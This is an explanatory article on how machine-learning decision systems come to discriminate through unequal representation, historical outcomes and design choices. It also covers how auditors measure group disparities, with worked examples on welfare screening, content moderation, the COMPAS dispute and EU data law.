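# Sources of discrimination in machine-learning decisions: unequal representation, historical outcome gaps and design choices

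## What the three routes are

In machine learning, a program derives a decision rule from past examples instead of a programmer writing the rule. Employers use such rules to sort job applicants, lenders to approve credit, welfare offices to choose which claims to check, and social media companies to find posts that break their policies. The decisions sometimes put one group at a disadvantage, such as women, people of a certain nationality or speakers of a certain dialect. This can happen even when nobody intended it and the program never received anyone's sex or ethnicity.

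Research on fairness in machine learning describes three common routes to discriminatory decisions. A group may be missing or scarce in the examples the system learns from (representation). The outcomes recorded in those examples may reflect past disadvantage (historical outcomes). The people who built the system may have made choices that affect groups unequally, such as what it predicts or how high a score triggers action (design). Distinguishing these routes is useful because they call for different remedies. Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, point out that collecting more data can make up for a group's absence, but does not help when records are wrong or accurately report an unjust past.

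### How a system learns a decision rule

Suppose a benefits office receives far more claims than its staff can check, and wants software to pick out the ones worth checking. It starts with 10,000 old claims that investigators have already checked. The file for each claim records the amount requested, the type of housing and whether the claimant has income from self-employment. A piece of information that the system may use is called a *feature*. The file also records the investigator's conclusion, "irregular" or "in order", which is called the *label*. The 10,000 labelled claims are the *training data*.

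The office must then choose a *target*, the quantity for the system to predict. The only candidate in the file is the investigator's conclusion. The office wants to know whether a claim is irregular, but an investigator can miss an irregularity or see one that is not there. The conclusion is therefore a *proxy* for irregularity, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for another, much as a postcode can be a proxy for ethnicity.

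Training is a search through candidate rules. In the standard method, which Kirat and colleagues describe under its technical name of empirical risk minimisation, the program looks for the rule *h* that makes this average as small as possible:

(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*h*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ stands for the features of claim *i*, *y*ᵢ for its label, *n* for the number of claims, and ℓ for a penalty that measures how far the prediction is from the label. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the formula gives the share of claims that the rule gets wrong. The formula has no term for groups, so a mistake about someone from a small minority counts as much as any other mistake.

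The rule that the search produces gives each new claim a *score*, and the office chooses a *cut-off* above which it acts. The city of Amsterdam built a system called Smart Check to screen welfare applications. Its cut-off was 0.56, according to the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, and applications with higher scores were investigated further. For the claimant, the office's action might mean a phone call or a payment that arrives weeks late.

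In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) use "algorithm" to cover two programs. The *trainer* takes past cases and produces a rule, and the *screener* is that rule. A good trainer also comes with a test on cases held out of training. They argue that once people have chosen the past cases, the outcome to predict, the available features and the training procedure, the screener follows mechanically. In their example, nobody decides by hand whether left-handedness should count against a police recruit. If left- and right-handed officers performed alike in the past data, the trainer will not select that feature. The choices that went into training will therefore usually explain a gap better than the code of the finished rule. Examining those choices requires the organisation to have kept the trainer and its data, which services that retrain continuously,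 such as web search, may not have done.

The United Kingdom's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a screen of this kind on requests for advances, which are early payments to new claimants of the benefit Universal Credit. The public record for DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes a binary classifier, which sorts requests into high risk of fraud or not. Its features are characteristics of the claim, and its target comes from the outcomes of earlier advances. Staff receive a mix of high-risk requests and a control group, which the department presents as a guard against human bias.

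### Direct and indirect discrimination

d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta (2019), in *Conscientious Classification*, put the two main legal notions into terms that a data scientist can use. *Direct discrimination*, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating people worse because they belong to a protected group. *Indirect discrimination*, or disparate impact, means applying a rule that does not mention the group but disadvantages its members without sufficient justification. Refusing a loan because the applicant is Black is direct. Refusing everyone who lives in certain postcodes, when a postcode has no bearing of its own on repayment, is their example of the indirect kind.

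Under the second definition, whether a practice is discriminatory depends largely on whether it is justified. Under US law as Kleinberg and colleagues described it in 2019, a security firm may require recruits to run at a certain speed even if far fewer women than men can reach it, provided the firm shows a strong connection between running speed and the job.

Direct discrimination by software can be tested fairly cleanly by changing only a claimant's group, keeping all other features constant, and seeing whether the decision changes. Nobody can run this test on a human official, who may not know what influenced them, but it is easy to run on a screener. A screener that never receives group membership passes automatically, even though other features can carry the same information. D'Alessandro and colleagues warn that the more features a system has, the harder it becomes to keep group membership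 out. Using a neutral-looking feature can also be direct discrimination if someone picked it because it would hurt the group. An office that deletes ethnicity from its files to avoid direct discrimination also loses its means of detecting indirect discrimination.

Now suppose the benefits screen flags 11% of claims from group A and 7% of claims from group B. These invented figures show one way in which that could come about:

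| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with self-employment income | 600, of which 90 flagged | 200, of which 30 flagged |
| Other claims | 400, of which 20 flagged | 800, of which 40 flagged |
| All claims | 1,000, of which 110 flagged (11%) | 1,000, of which 70 flagged (7%) |

The screen flags 15% of self-employed claims and 5% of other claims, regardless of the claimant's group. The gap between groups comes entirely from their different mixes of claims. Changing a claimant's group but not their income changes nothing, so by the test above there is no direct discrimination. Whether there is indirect discrimination depends on whether self-employment income is linked to irregular claims closely enough to justify the burden, which can't be determined from the flagging figures. The office has a defence if that link exists, but the defence looks weak if investigators merely used to suspect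 the self-employed.

Groups can also differ in the outcome that the system predicts. Kleinberg and colleagues cite figures showing that the US poverty rate is twice as high among Black people as among white people, and that Black households have about one-seventh the average net worth of white households. They argue that it would be remarkable if such unequal circumstances did not affect people's later outcomes. A rule that predicts those outcomes accurately will then give the groups different average scores. Discrimination elsewhere may well have caused the differences, but on their account US law does not hold the user of the screening rule responsible for that reason alone.

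How far a disparity supports a legal claim also depends on the jurisdiction. Kirat and colleagues compared US and EU law in 2022 and found that US claimants had to identify the specific rule or practice that caused the disparity, while EU claimants could establish an initial case more easily.

The DWP's experience shows that a measured disparity may not lead to a finding of discrimination. In February 2024 the department analysed a machine-learning system that vets Universal Credit payments and found statistically significant disparities in referrals and outcomes for every protected characteristic it examined, including age, disability and nationality, as Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported. The fairness assessment for DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* sets such figures beside the scale of advances fraud, the safeguards around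 the model and the effect on how quickly people receive their money before considering whether a disparity represents a risk of discrimination. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which oversees the rights of EU citizens in the UK, took up concerns about nationality and closed the matter in August 2026 with no further action, according to IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). That decision was about whether the IMA should act and does not change the disparity the department measured in 2024.

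### Representation, historical outcomes and design

Unequal *representation* leads to unequal results when the training data contain too few examples of a group, or too unusual a selection of them, for the rule to fit that group. For example, developers trained most face recognition systems on collections dominated by light-skinned men, and the systems perform worse on darker-skinned women. Having few examples of a group does harm mainly when the same features mean different things in different groups. Suppose 95% of the office's old claims come from one group, and irregular earnings are a warning sign in that group but normal in the other, where many people do seasonal work. Training to reduce average error would favor a rule that errs on 4% of the majority's claims and 30% of the minority's over one that errs on 6% of both, because the first rule's average error is 5.3% and the second's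 is 6%.

With *historical outcomes*, a group may be fully represented in the data, but the outcomes recorded for it are the source of the problem. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, prepared for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, imagined an employer that had consistently rejected jobseekers with degrees from women's colleges. A system trained on those decisions learns to reject them too. This is called *label bias* because the labels misrepresent merit in one direction for one group. But accurate labels can also carry past disadvantage. If a group's poverty leads to more missed paperwork, its *base rate* (the share of its members who have the outcome) is higher, and the screen will reproduce the difference. In Amsterdam the concern was label bias. The training data came from past investigations, and Lighthouse Reports noted that case workers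 may have been more likely to mislabel a non-Dutch applicant as worth investigating.

*Design* covers the choices of the people who build and run the system, including the target, the features and the cut-off. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a firm that records which high school each applicant attended but not how well the applicant did there. Because US schools remain segregated and minority students on average attend worse ones, the firm can't tell strong students at weak schools from their classmates. This can happen even if its records are accurate, and the firm could collect the grades. In the benefits office, the cut-off can have a similar effect. Lowering it flags more irregular claims but also more honest ones, and if the honest claimants who score just below the old cut-off come mostly from one group, that group faces most of the extra checks.

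One system can go wrong by several routes at once. Smart Check's training data reflected the judgements of past case workers. It also contained only people who had already been investigated, and they were quite unlike the population that applies for welfare.

### Content classification: matching and predicting

*Content classification* means sorting text, images or video into categories such as hate speech or spam, usually to remove, rank or label them. Errors can lead to *over-moderation*, which is acting on content that breaks no rule, or *under-moderation*, which is leaving up content that breaks one.

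*Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020) distinguishes two different techniques that go by this name. *Matching* looks for copies of known items. Software turns each banned image or video into a hash, a short string of data that identifies it, and compares every new upload with the stored list. Cryptographic hashes are of little use here because changing the colour of one pixel produces an entirely different string. Platforms favour perceptual hashes, which record features such as shapes and edges and so still match after an image is cropped or watermarked. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which finds known images of child abuse, is a matching system. After the attack on mosques in Christchurch in March 2019, people tried to upload the attacker's video to Facebook at least 1.5 million times within 24 hours. The company blocked about 1.2 million copies automatically and added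 hashes of some 800 versions to a database that it shares with other firms.

*Prediction* deals with items that nobody has seen before. People label a large collection of comments, a trainer derives a rule from them, and the rule scores each new comment, just as the benefits screen scores a claim. Perspective, a tool that Google's sister company Jigsaw announced in 2017, scores comments for toxicity this way. The boundary between prediction and matching blurs because two photographs taken milliseconds apart are different files, yet a matching system should treat them as the same.

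The three routes describe learned rules, so they apply in full only to prediction. A matching system does not learn a general rule from its examples and finds only what somebody put on the list. It can still be unfair because of what people choose to list, or because it matches content without considering context. Gorwa and colleagues report that YouTube's copyright system, Content ID, may correctly recognise a clip but have no good way to distinguish infringement from parody or teaching, which the law may permit.

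A benefit claim is either irregular or not, even if the investigator gets it wrong, but there may be no fact about whether a comment is offensive beyond what people think. Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017), in *Like trainer, like bot?*, studied 100,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each rated by ten paid workers on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy contribution", and argued that no classifier built on such ratings can be neutral. They also noted that the affected groups need not be ones that discrimination law protects. For example, a platform may worry that its filter removes more comments from one political side than from the other.

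### Where the division comes from

There is no official list of causes, and the three routes condense the different classifications that authors use. The first two routes often appear as a pair. *Big Data, Data Science, and Civil Rights* (2017) separates a shortage of minority examples from prejudiced past assessments. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023), a study of hiring models, makes the same distinction and calls the shortage "differential representation". The third route combines what other authors say about the builders' choices. d'Alessandro and colleagues, for example, link causes of discrimination to each stage of a data project, from choosing the event to predict to setting the policy for acting on scores.

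The oldest well-known taxonomy, from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), predates most of this technology and has three categories. Pre-existing bias enters a system from society's institutions and attitudes. Technical bias arises from technical constraints and decisions. Emergent bias appears only once a system is in use, for instance when its users differ from those its designers had in mind.

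Barocas and Selbst's law article *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014, revised until 2016) is probably the most influential account for learned decisions. In their testimony, they summarise the mechanisms as defining the problem, learning from tainted or skewed examples, using features too coarse to tell members of a group apart ("granularity"), and proxies. They add masking, the use of data mining to hide deliberate discrimination. Kleinberg and colleagues instead sort by the builder's choices of outcome, inputs and training procedure, and claim that these three account for all discrimination in the screening. Alexandra Chouldechova and Aaron Roth, in *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), name bias encoded in data, minimising average error, which fits the majority, and the need to explore. The need to explore arises because a system often gets outcome data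 only for the people it acted on, as when an office checks only high-scoring claims and never discovers what the others contained.

| Taxonomy | Representation | Historical outcomes | Design | None of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and Nissenbaum | | Pre-existing bias | Technical bias | Emergent bias |
| Barocas and Selbst | Skewed examples | Tainted examples | Problem definition; granularity; proxies | Masking |
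| Kleinberg and colleagues | Training procedure (which past cases) | Outcomes or inputs that record human judgements | Choice of outcome; choice of inputs | A penalty hidden in the code on purpose |
| Chouldechova and Roth | Average error fits the majority; need to explore (missing outcomes) | Bias encoded in data | | Need to explore (who bears the cost) |
| Kirat and colleagues | Selection bias | Measurement bias; societal bias | Algorithmic bias | |

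Several of these placements are debatable. Chouldechova and Roth classify predicting crime from arrest records as a case of biased data, since police arrest more people where they patrol more. In the scheme of Kleinberg and colleagues, it is a poor choice of outcome. Both descriptions are accurate, because the records are skewed and someone chose to predict them. Training to minimize average error also fits more than one route. Kirat and colleagues reproduce an experiment on artificial data in which ordinary training gave a rule that was right for 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority. Training to reduce the worst-off group's error instead gave 83% and 82%, nearly closing the gap but lowering the majority's accuracy by 14 points. The minority was just as scarce the second time, so the original gap was partly due to the objective as well as the data.

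The researchers disagree about substance as well as labels. Kirat and colleagues count accurate data about an unequal society as a source of bias, because a system that reproduces the inequality can do harm. Kleinberg and colleagues regard this as a social problem that an algorithm might help to correct, not as discrimination by the algorithm. The historical-outcomes route follows the broader usage, so placing a gap in this category identifies where the gap came from but doesn't settle whether anyone broke the law.

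The three routes exclude deliberate discrimination because they describe how inequality arises without anyone intending it, but deliberate discrimination can work in the same ways. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a firm that purposely hires its least productive minority applicants for a while, so that a system trained on the results will give other minority applicants lower scores. Barocas and Selbst think such schemes are less pressing than unintended discrimination, which they expect to be far more common and easier to overlook. Use in the wrong setting is harder to exclude. Suppose the benefits office lends its screen to a city with many seasonal workers, and the screen fails them. The mistake was using the screen on a population it wasn't built for, though one could also say that seasonal workers were missing from the training data.

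## Measuring whether groups are treated unequally

Anyone who suspects a gap between groups has to measure it before tracing its source, and the choice of measure can determine whether a gap appears. It helps to work in a fixed order, first naming the decision and the people whom each kind of error harms, then choosing the groups, then the rates, then computing those rates with a margin of uncertainty, and only then testing whether the groups differ. The order matters because an organisation that looks at the figures first can pick a rate on which it does well.

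### The decision, its errors and the groups

A screen can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a case without the outcome that the screen flags, such as an honest claim that the benefits office sends for investigation. A *false negative* is a case with the outcome that the screen lets through. In the benefits office, a false positive makes an honest claimant wait for money, and a false negative costs the office money.

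Which errors harm people depends on how a score is used. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) studied scores that predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. A high score can bring a harsher penalty, so people wrongly given high scores are harmed. But some programmes use such scores to decide who gets help with staying out of trouble, and there the people who lose out are those who need help but score too low. In hiring, flagged applicants are invited to interview, so good applicants who aren't flagged lose out.

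Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Fairness* that fairness measures can show that decisions are evenly distributed without showing whether the available decisions are acceptable. For example, a lender that only grants or refuses loans could also offer different terms.

The obvious groups to compare first are those protected by discrimination law, but equal rates across broad groups can hide unequal rates within them. Suppose a screen wrongly flags 5% of honest men and 15% of honest women in group A, and 15% of honest men and 5% of honest women in group B. If these four subgroups are the same size, the rate is 10% for each group and each sex, and the disparity shows only when the subgroups are compared. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* describes methods that check a very large number of such subgroups, though someone must still decide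 which characteristics may define them.

Measurements of unequal treatment also depend on who is in the data. A lender can treat its applicants equally even though its advertising has steered one group away from applying. An office that checks only flagged claims lacks outcomes for the rest, a problem that Mitchell and colleagues discuss as selective labels. The office can estimate those outcomes by investigating a random sample of the unflagged claims. If 9 of 90 claims sampled from a group's 800 unflagged claims are irregular, about 80 of the 800 probably are.

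### Four rates from one table

Suppose investigators have checked every claim from 1,000 members of each of two groups, flagged or not. These invented figures give all the usual measures:

| | How to compute it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular and flagged | count | 400 | 160 |
| Irregular, not flagged | count | 100 | 40 |
| In order but flagged | count | 100 | 40 |
| In order, not flagged | count | 400 | 760 |
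| Base rate | irregular ÷ all | 50% | 20% |
| *Selection rate* | flagged ÷ all | 50% | 20% |
| *False positive rate* (FPR) | in order but flagged ÷ all in order | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 800 = 5% |
| *False negative rate* (FNR) | irregular but not flagged ÷ all irregular | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 200 = 20% |
| *Positive predictive value* (PPV) | irregular and flagged ÷ all flagged | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% |

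In both groups, the screen catches 80% of irregular claims and 80% of its flags are correct. An investigator reviewing the flagged files will therefore see no difference in quality between the groups. Yet an honest member of group A is four times as likely to face investigation as an honest member of group B.

The selection rate shows how the burden of checks falls on each group as a whole. The false positive rate is the chance that an honest person is flagged, and the false negative rate is the share of a group's irregular claims that are missed. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged claims that are in fact irregular. Only the selection rate can be calculated without outcome data. The other three treat the recorded outcome as true, so wrong labels distort them.

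### Why the rates cannot all match

The gap in the example follows from arithmetic. Take a group of *n* people with base rate *p*. The number of correct flags is *np*(1 − FNR). For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, which is one wrong flag for every four right ones when PPV is 80%. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the *n*(1 − *p*) people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

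FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%, and for group B it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%. Only the first factor differs. Chouldechova used this identity to show that two groups with different base rates and the same positive predictive value cannot also have the same false positive and false negative rates, unless the screen never flags anyone wrongly.

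An office can still choose which rate to leave unequal, but each choice has drawbacks. If it lowered group A's false positive rate to 5% while keeping 80% of flags right, the screen could wrongly flag only 25 people in the group and rightly flag only 100, missing 400 of the group's 500 irregular claims. The office could instead equalise both error rates by raising group B's false positive rate to 20%. It would then investigate 120 more honest people in group B, half the flags there would be wrong, and nobody in group A would be better off. Separate cut-offs for the two groups can produce less extreme compromises, and Chouldechova thinks that letting the predictive values differ may be preferable in some cases.

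Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores before a cut-off is applied. They set three conditions. The first is *calibration*, which means, for example, that 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 should have the outcome. The second is that people with the outcome should have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people without the outcome should also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

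A short calculation shows why. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, *p*. If *s* is the average score of people with the outcome and *t* is the average score of people without it, then *ps* + (1 − *p*)*t* = *p*, which rearranges to (1 − *p*)*t* = *p*(1 − *s*). If *s* is 0.7 in both groups, *t* has to be 0.3 where the base rate is 50% and 0.075 where it is 20%. The two values of *t* can be equal only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect (*s* = 1 and *t* = 0). An approximate version of the theorem shows that nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem applies to human judges as much as to software.

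Equal selection rates also conflict with equal error rates, as *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) discusses. If both groups have the same error rates, their selection rates differ by the gap in base rates multiplied by (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate). With both error rates at 20% and base rates of 50% and 20%, selection rates differ by 18 percentage points. The difference disappears only if the base rates are equal or the screen flags honest and irregular claims at the same rate, which would make it useless for telling them apart.

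### The COMPAS dispute

Both proofs grew out of an argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool from the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In May 2016 the newsroom ProPublica compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with arrests over the following two years. The counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* give these rates when a score of 5 or more counts as a flag:

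| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have had a higher-risk score. Northpointe replied that a flag was about equally likely to be correct for both groups, as the last row shows. Other critics showed that the scores were calibrated. These claims are compatible because the identity implies that, with base rates of 51% and 39% and similar predictive values, the groups had to differ in at least one error rate.

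That explanation doesn't make the errors harmless. Chouldechova considered a case where a high score brings the maximum penalty and a low score the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the gap between groups in the average penalty is then the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a high score meant 30 extra days in jail, black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about six days more on average than white defendants who did not. More serious records explain only part of the gap. Among people who were not rearrested, the odds of a high score were 2.6 times higher for black defendants, and 1.7 times higher after adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and severity of the charge.

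*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing error in the data that had inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error changes the base rates and predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so it does not overturn ProPublica's main finding.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, objected more fundamentally that error rates are a poor test of discrimination because they shift with base rates even when a decision-maker holds everyone to the same standard. Suppose every defendant has either a 60% or a 10% risk of reoffending, the risk scores are accurate, and a court detains everyone above 50%. Group A has 500 high-risk and 500 low-risk members, and group B has 200 high-risk and 800 low-risk members. In group A, 200 of the 650 people who would not reoffend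 are detained, a false positive rate of 31%. In group B the figure is 80 of 800, or 10%, even though the court treats people of equal risk identically.

In the Broward County data, 21% of black and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel supposed that society would detain anyone with a risk above 25%. The best way to equalise false positive rates would then be to detain white defendants with a risk above 17% and black defendants with a risk above 31%. They argue that this can hurt both groups, because white defendants with a fairly low risk go to jail and black communities, where most victims of black offenders live, face more crime. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues had already proved in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) that a rule which weighs crimes prevented against people detained does best with a single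 cut-off, and that requiring equal false positive or selection rates generally leads to different cut-offs across groups.

A score can be equally informative about two groups and still have a higher false positive rate for one of them. A common measure of how informative a score is, the AUC, is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen person who reoffends above a randomly chosen person who does not. Random guessing gives 0.5. Corbett-Davies and Goel obtained 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. They could equalise the false positive rates by making the scores of black defendants less precise, but only once the AUC had fallen to 0.57. A group's false positive rate can even improve while its situation gets worse. If police start arresting many low-risk black people for minor drug offences and courts release them all before trial, the false positive rate for black defendants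 falls because its denominator now includes more people.

This is a strong argument against treating a gap in error rates as proof of discrimination, but it depends on good risk estimates. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that calibrated scores can still be discriminatory. A bank that scores applicants only by neighbourhood may have perfectly calibrated scores and still turn away creditworthy black applicants whose income and credit history would have qualified them. The argument also depends on accurate base rates, and both sides measured reoffending by arrests, which may not reflect actual reoffending. A difference in false positive rates is therefore a reason to examine the base rates and how they were recorded, and to check whether the score ignores information that would separate safe from risky members of the group.

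### How many cases a small group leaves

The false positive rate is calculated only from people without the outcome, and a small group may have very few of them. Suppose an audit covers 1,000 people, 40 of them in group C. If half of those 40 have the outcome, the group's false positive rate is calculated from the other 20. If the true rate were 5%, the audit would have a 36% chance of finding no false positives in the group.

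An interval makes this visible. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The intervals here use Wilson's formula, which works better for small samples than the usual "plus or minus two standard errors":

| False positives | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: 100 of 500 | 20% | 17% to 24% |
| Group B: 40 of 800 | 5% | 4% to 7% |
| Group C: 2 of 20 | 10% | 3% to 30% |

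Checking whether intervals overlap is a rough guide, and it is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself. The difference between groups A and B is 15 percentage points, with an interval from 11 to 19, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The difference between C and B is 5 points, with an interval from about −2 to 25. This gap would not be statistically significant, but the audit was too small to rule out a real difference. The observed rate in C is twice as high as in B, and the true rate could be several times as high. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 5% and 10%, an auditor needs about 435 people without the outcome in each group, or about 870 people per group at a base rate of 50%.

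ProPublica used a statistical model to compare each ethnic group's odds of a higher COMPAS score with those of white defendants, holding age, criminal record and later arrests constant. The odds for black defendants were 1.6 times those for white defendants, with an interval from 1.4 to 1.8. The estimate for Native American defendants was much larger, at 4.0, but its interval ran from 0.9 to 18. That is too wide to conclude either that COMPAS treated Native American and white defendants alike or that it put Native Americans at a fourfold disadvantage.

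With very large samples, by contrast, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, such as 5.0% versus 5.1% with a million honest claimants in each group. Someone still has to decide whether the difference matters. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Ten comparisons on each of four rates make 40 tests, and at the customary 5% level about two will look significant by chance even if no gap exists. An auditor can limit these false alarms by naming the most important comparisons in advance.

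An auditor who can send test cases to a system can often use fewer of them by choosing each one in light of earlier answers. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) tested this by estimating the gap in AUC between groups for a hate-speech classifier with a large, deliberately built-in bias, using a pool of about 50,000 comments. The method tracks the largest and smallest gaps compatible with the answers so far, then sends the comments on which these two possibilities differ most. It took 144 comments on average to come within 0.02 of the true gap, compared with 5,956 when sampling evenly across groups. The saving was smaller for a commercial language model that guessed people's professions from biographies and had a much smaller gap, where the method took 340 queries instead of 1,748. The auditor still needs correct labels and group membership for the whole pool.

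### When nobody recorded the group

Many organisations don't record ethnicity, religion or disability, so they can't compare outcomes by group. The most direct remedy is to ask a sample of people, telling them that their answers won't affect the decision. People who distrust the organisation may decline, and if the model flags them more often than others, the survey will understate the gap between groups. Sometimes another body holds the information and can match it to the decisions, returning only counts for each group.

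An auditor who cannot obtain data on group membership can estimate it. In the United States, analysts often combine surnames and addresses with census figures to estimate the probability that someone belongs to an ethnic group. Mistakes in these guesses usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose the true false positive rate (the share of honest people who are flagged) is 20% in group A and 5% in group B, the groups have equal numbers of honest people, and 80% of the guesses are right in each. The people whom the auditor places in group A will then show a rate of 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%, and those placed in group B a rate of 8%, so the gap appears to be 9 points instead of 15. An auditor who knows the accuracy of the guesses can recover the true gap by dividing 9 by 0.6 (the 80% that are right minus the 20% that are wrong), but only if wrong guesses are unrelated to flagging. They may be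 related, because members of a minority who live in mostly white, prosperous districts are easier to misclassify and perhaps less likely to be flagged.

Tests that use fictitious applicants don't need records. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, describes an experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with pairs of CVs that were identical except for the name. CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more invitations than those with black-sounding names. Like changing only the group in a claim sent to a screener, this method mainly detects direct discrimination, because the CVs in each pair share a neighbourhood and a work history. It can't provide error rates, because invented applicants never go on to do the job well or badly.

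### What EU law allows

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of certain sensitive data unless an exception applies. These data include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. An employer can therefore compare men with women on an ordinary legal basis but needs an exception to compare ethnic groups.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, now offers such an exception to more organisations. Its original text allowed only providers of high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit and welfare, to use sensitive data to find and correct bias. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), and entered into force three days later, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules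 of AI*. The new Article 4a extends the permission to providers of other AI systems and models and to the organisations that use them, called deployers. The permission is available now, although the obligations for high-risk systems start only in 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports.

According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the use must be exceptional and strictly necessary, and synthetic or anonymised data must be inadequate for the purpose. The organisation must restrict re-use of the data, protect it with state-of-the-art security and delete it after correcting the bias. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities had asked for tight limits of this kind in January 2026. An auditor should therefore plan the comparisons before collecting any data, and keep the counts for each group so that later audits can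 use them for comparison.

Article 4a allows an organisation to use sensitive data, but it doesn't require claimants or applicants to reveal their ethnicity. It also applies only to providers and deployers, so a newsroom or university that audits someone else's system would need a different legal basis under the GDPR.

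## When a group is missing or scarce in the data

Having too few training examples hurts some groups badly but barely affects others. When an audit has confirmed that a system makes more errors on one group, people often suspect, reasonably, that the training data contain too few members of that group. Counting them is easy, but finding out whether scarcity is hurting the group usually takes an experiment.

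### How training favours the larger group

Suppose the training data contain 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, and the search has come down to two rules:

| | Rule X | Rule Y |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate in group A | 5% | 10% |
| Error rate in group B | 30% | 10% |
| Errors with 900 from A and 100 from B | 45 + 30 = 75 | 90 + 10 = 100 |
| Errors with 500 from each | 25 + 150 = 175 | 50 + 50 = 100 |

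Training selects the rule that makes fewer mistakes in total. On the original data it selects rule X, because switching to rule Y would add 45 errors in group A and remove only 20 in group B. With 500 examples from each group, it selects rule Y. The two rules tie when group B makes up 20% of the examples, so an organisation that raised B's share from 10% to 15% would see no improvement. Real training compares far more than two rules, and the change is usually more gradual.

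If applicants keep arriving in the ratio of 900 to 100, rule Y raises the number of errors per 1,000 applicants from 75 to 100 and doubles group A's error rate. A rule that erred on 5% of group A and 10% of group B would avoid both increases, but rebalancing can't produce such a rule if the data lack the information the rule needs.

### Too few examples, a different pattern or an unusual sample

The arithmetic above assumes that the examples show reliably how well each rule works for group B. Five examples would not. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, give a simple case in which the effect of having few examples can be calculated exactly. Two groups share the same relationship between features and outcome, except that one group's outcomes are higher by a constant amount. The expected squared error for a group is then

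σ² × (1 + 1/*m* + a term of order *d*/*n*)

where σ² is noise that no rule can remove, *m* is the number of examples from the group, *n* is the number from both groups together and *d* is the number of features. Everyone's data help to estimate the shared relationship, but only the group's own data help to estimate its constant. With 10 examples the group's own term adds 10% to the unavoidable error, and with 1,000 it adds 0.1%. New examples are the remedy here. Telling the system who belongs to the group may backfire, because it then has to learn more about the group from the same few cases. Rolf and colleagues found that errors on scarce groups could rise more steeply when group membership was among the features.

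A group may instead follow a pattern that a single shared rule cannot fit. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* uses the example of predicting college performance from SAT scores when majority students hire tutors, take the test several times and report only their best score. Suppose this adds 100 points, so that a minority student with 1,150 is as well prepared as a majority student with 1,250. A cut-off of 1,250 then suits the majority but rejects well-prepared minority students. Collecting ten times as much data from both groups would not fix this. Balancing the groups would move the cut-off to somewhere between 1,150 and 1,250 and spread the errors across both. Adding a feature, such as the number of times a student sat the test, could work better. Separate rules for each group could too, but they are probably illegal in US hiring, according to *Oversampling Higher-Performing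 Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly*.

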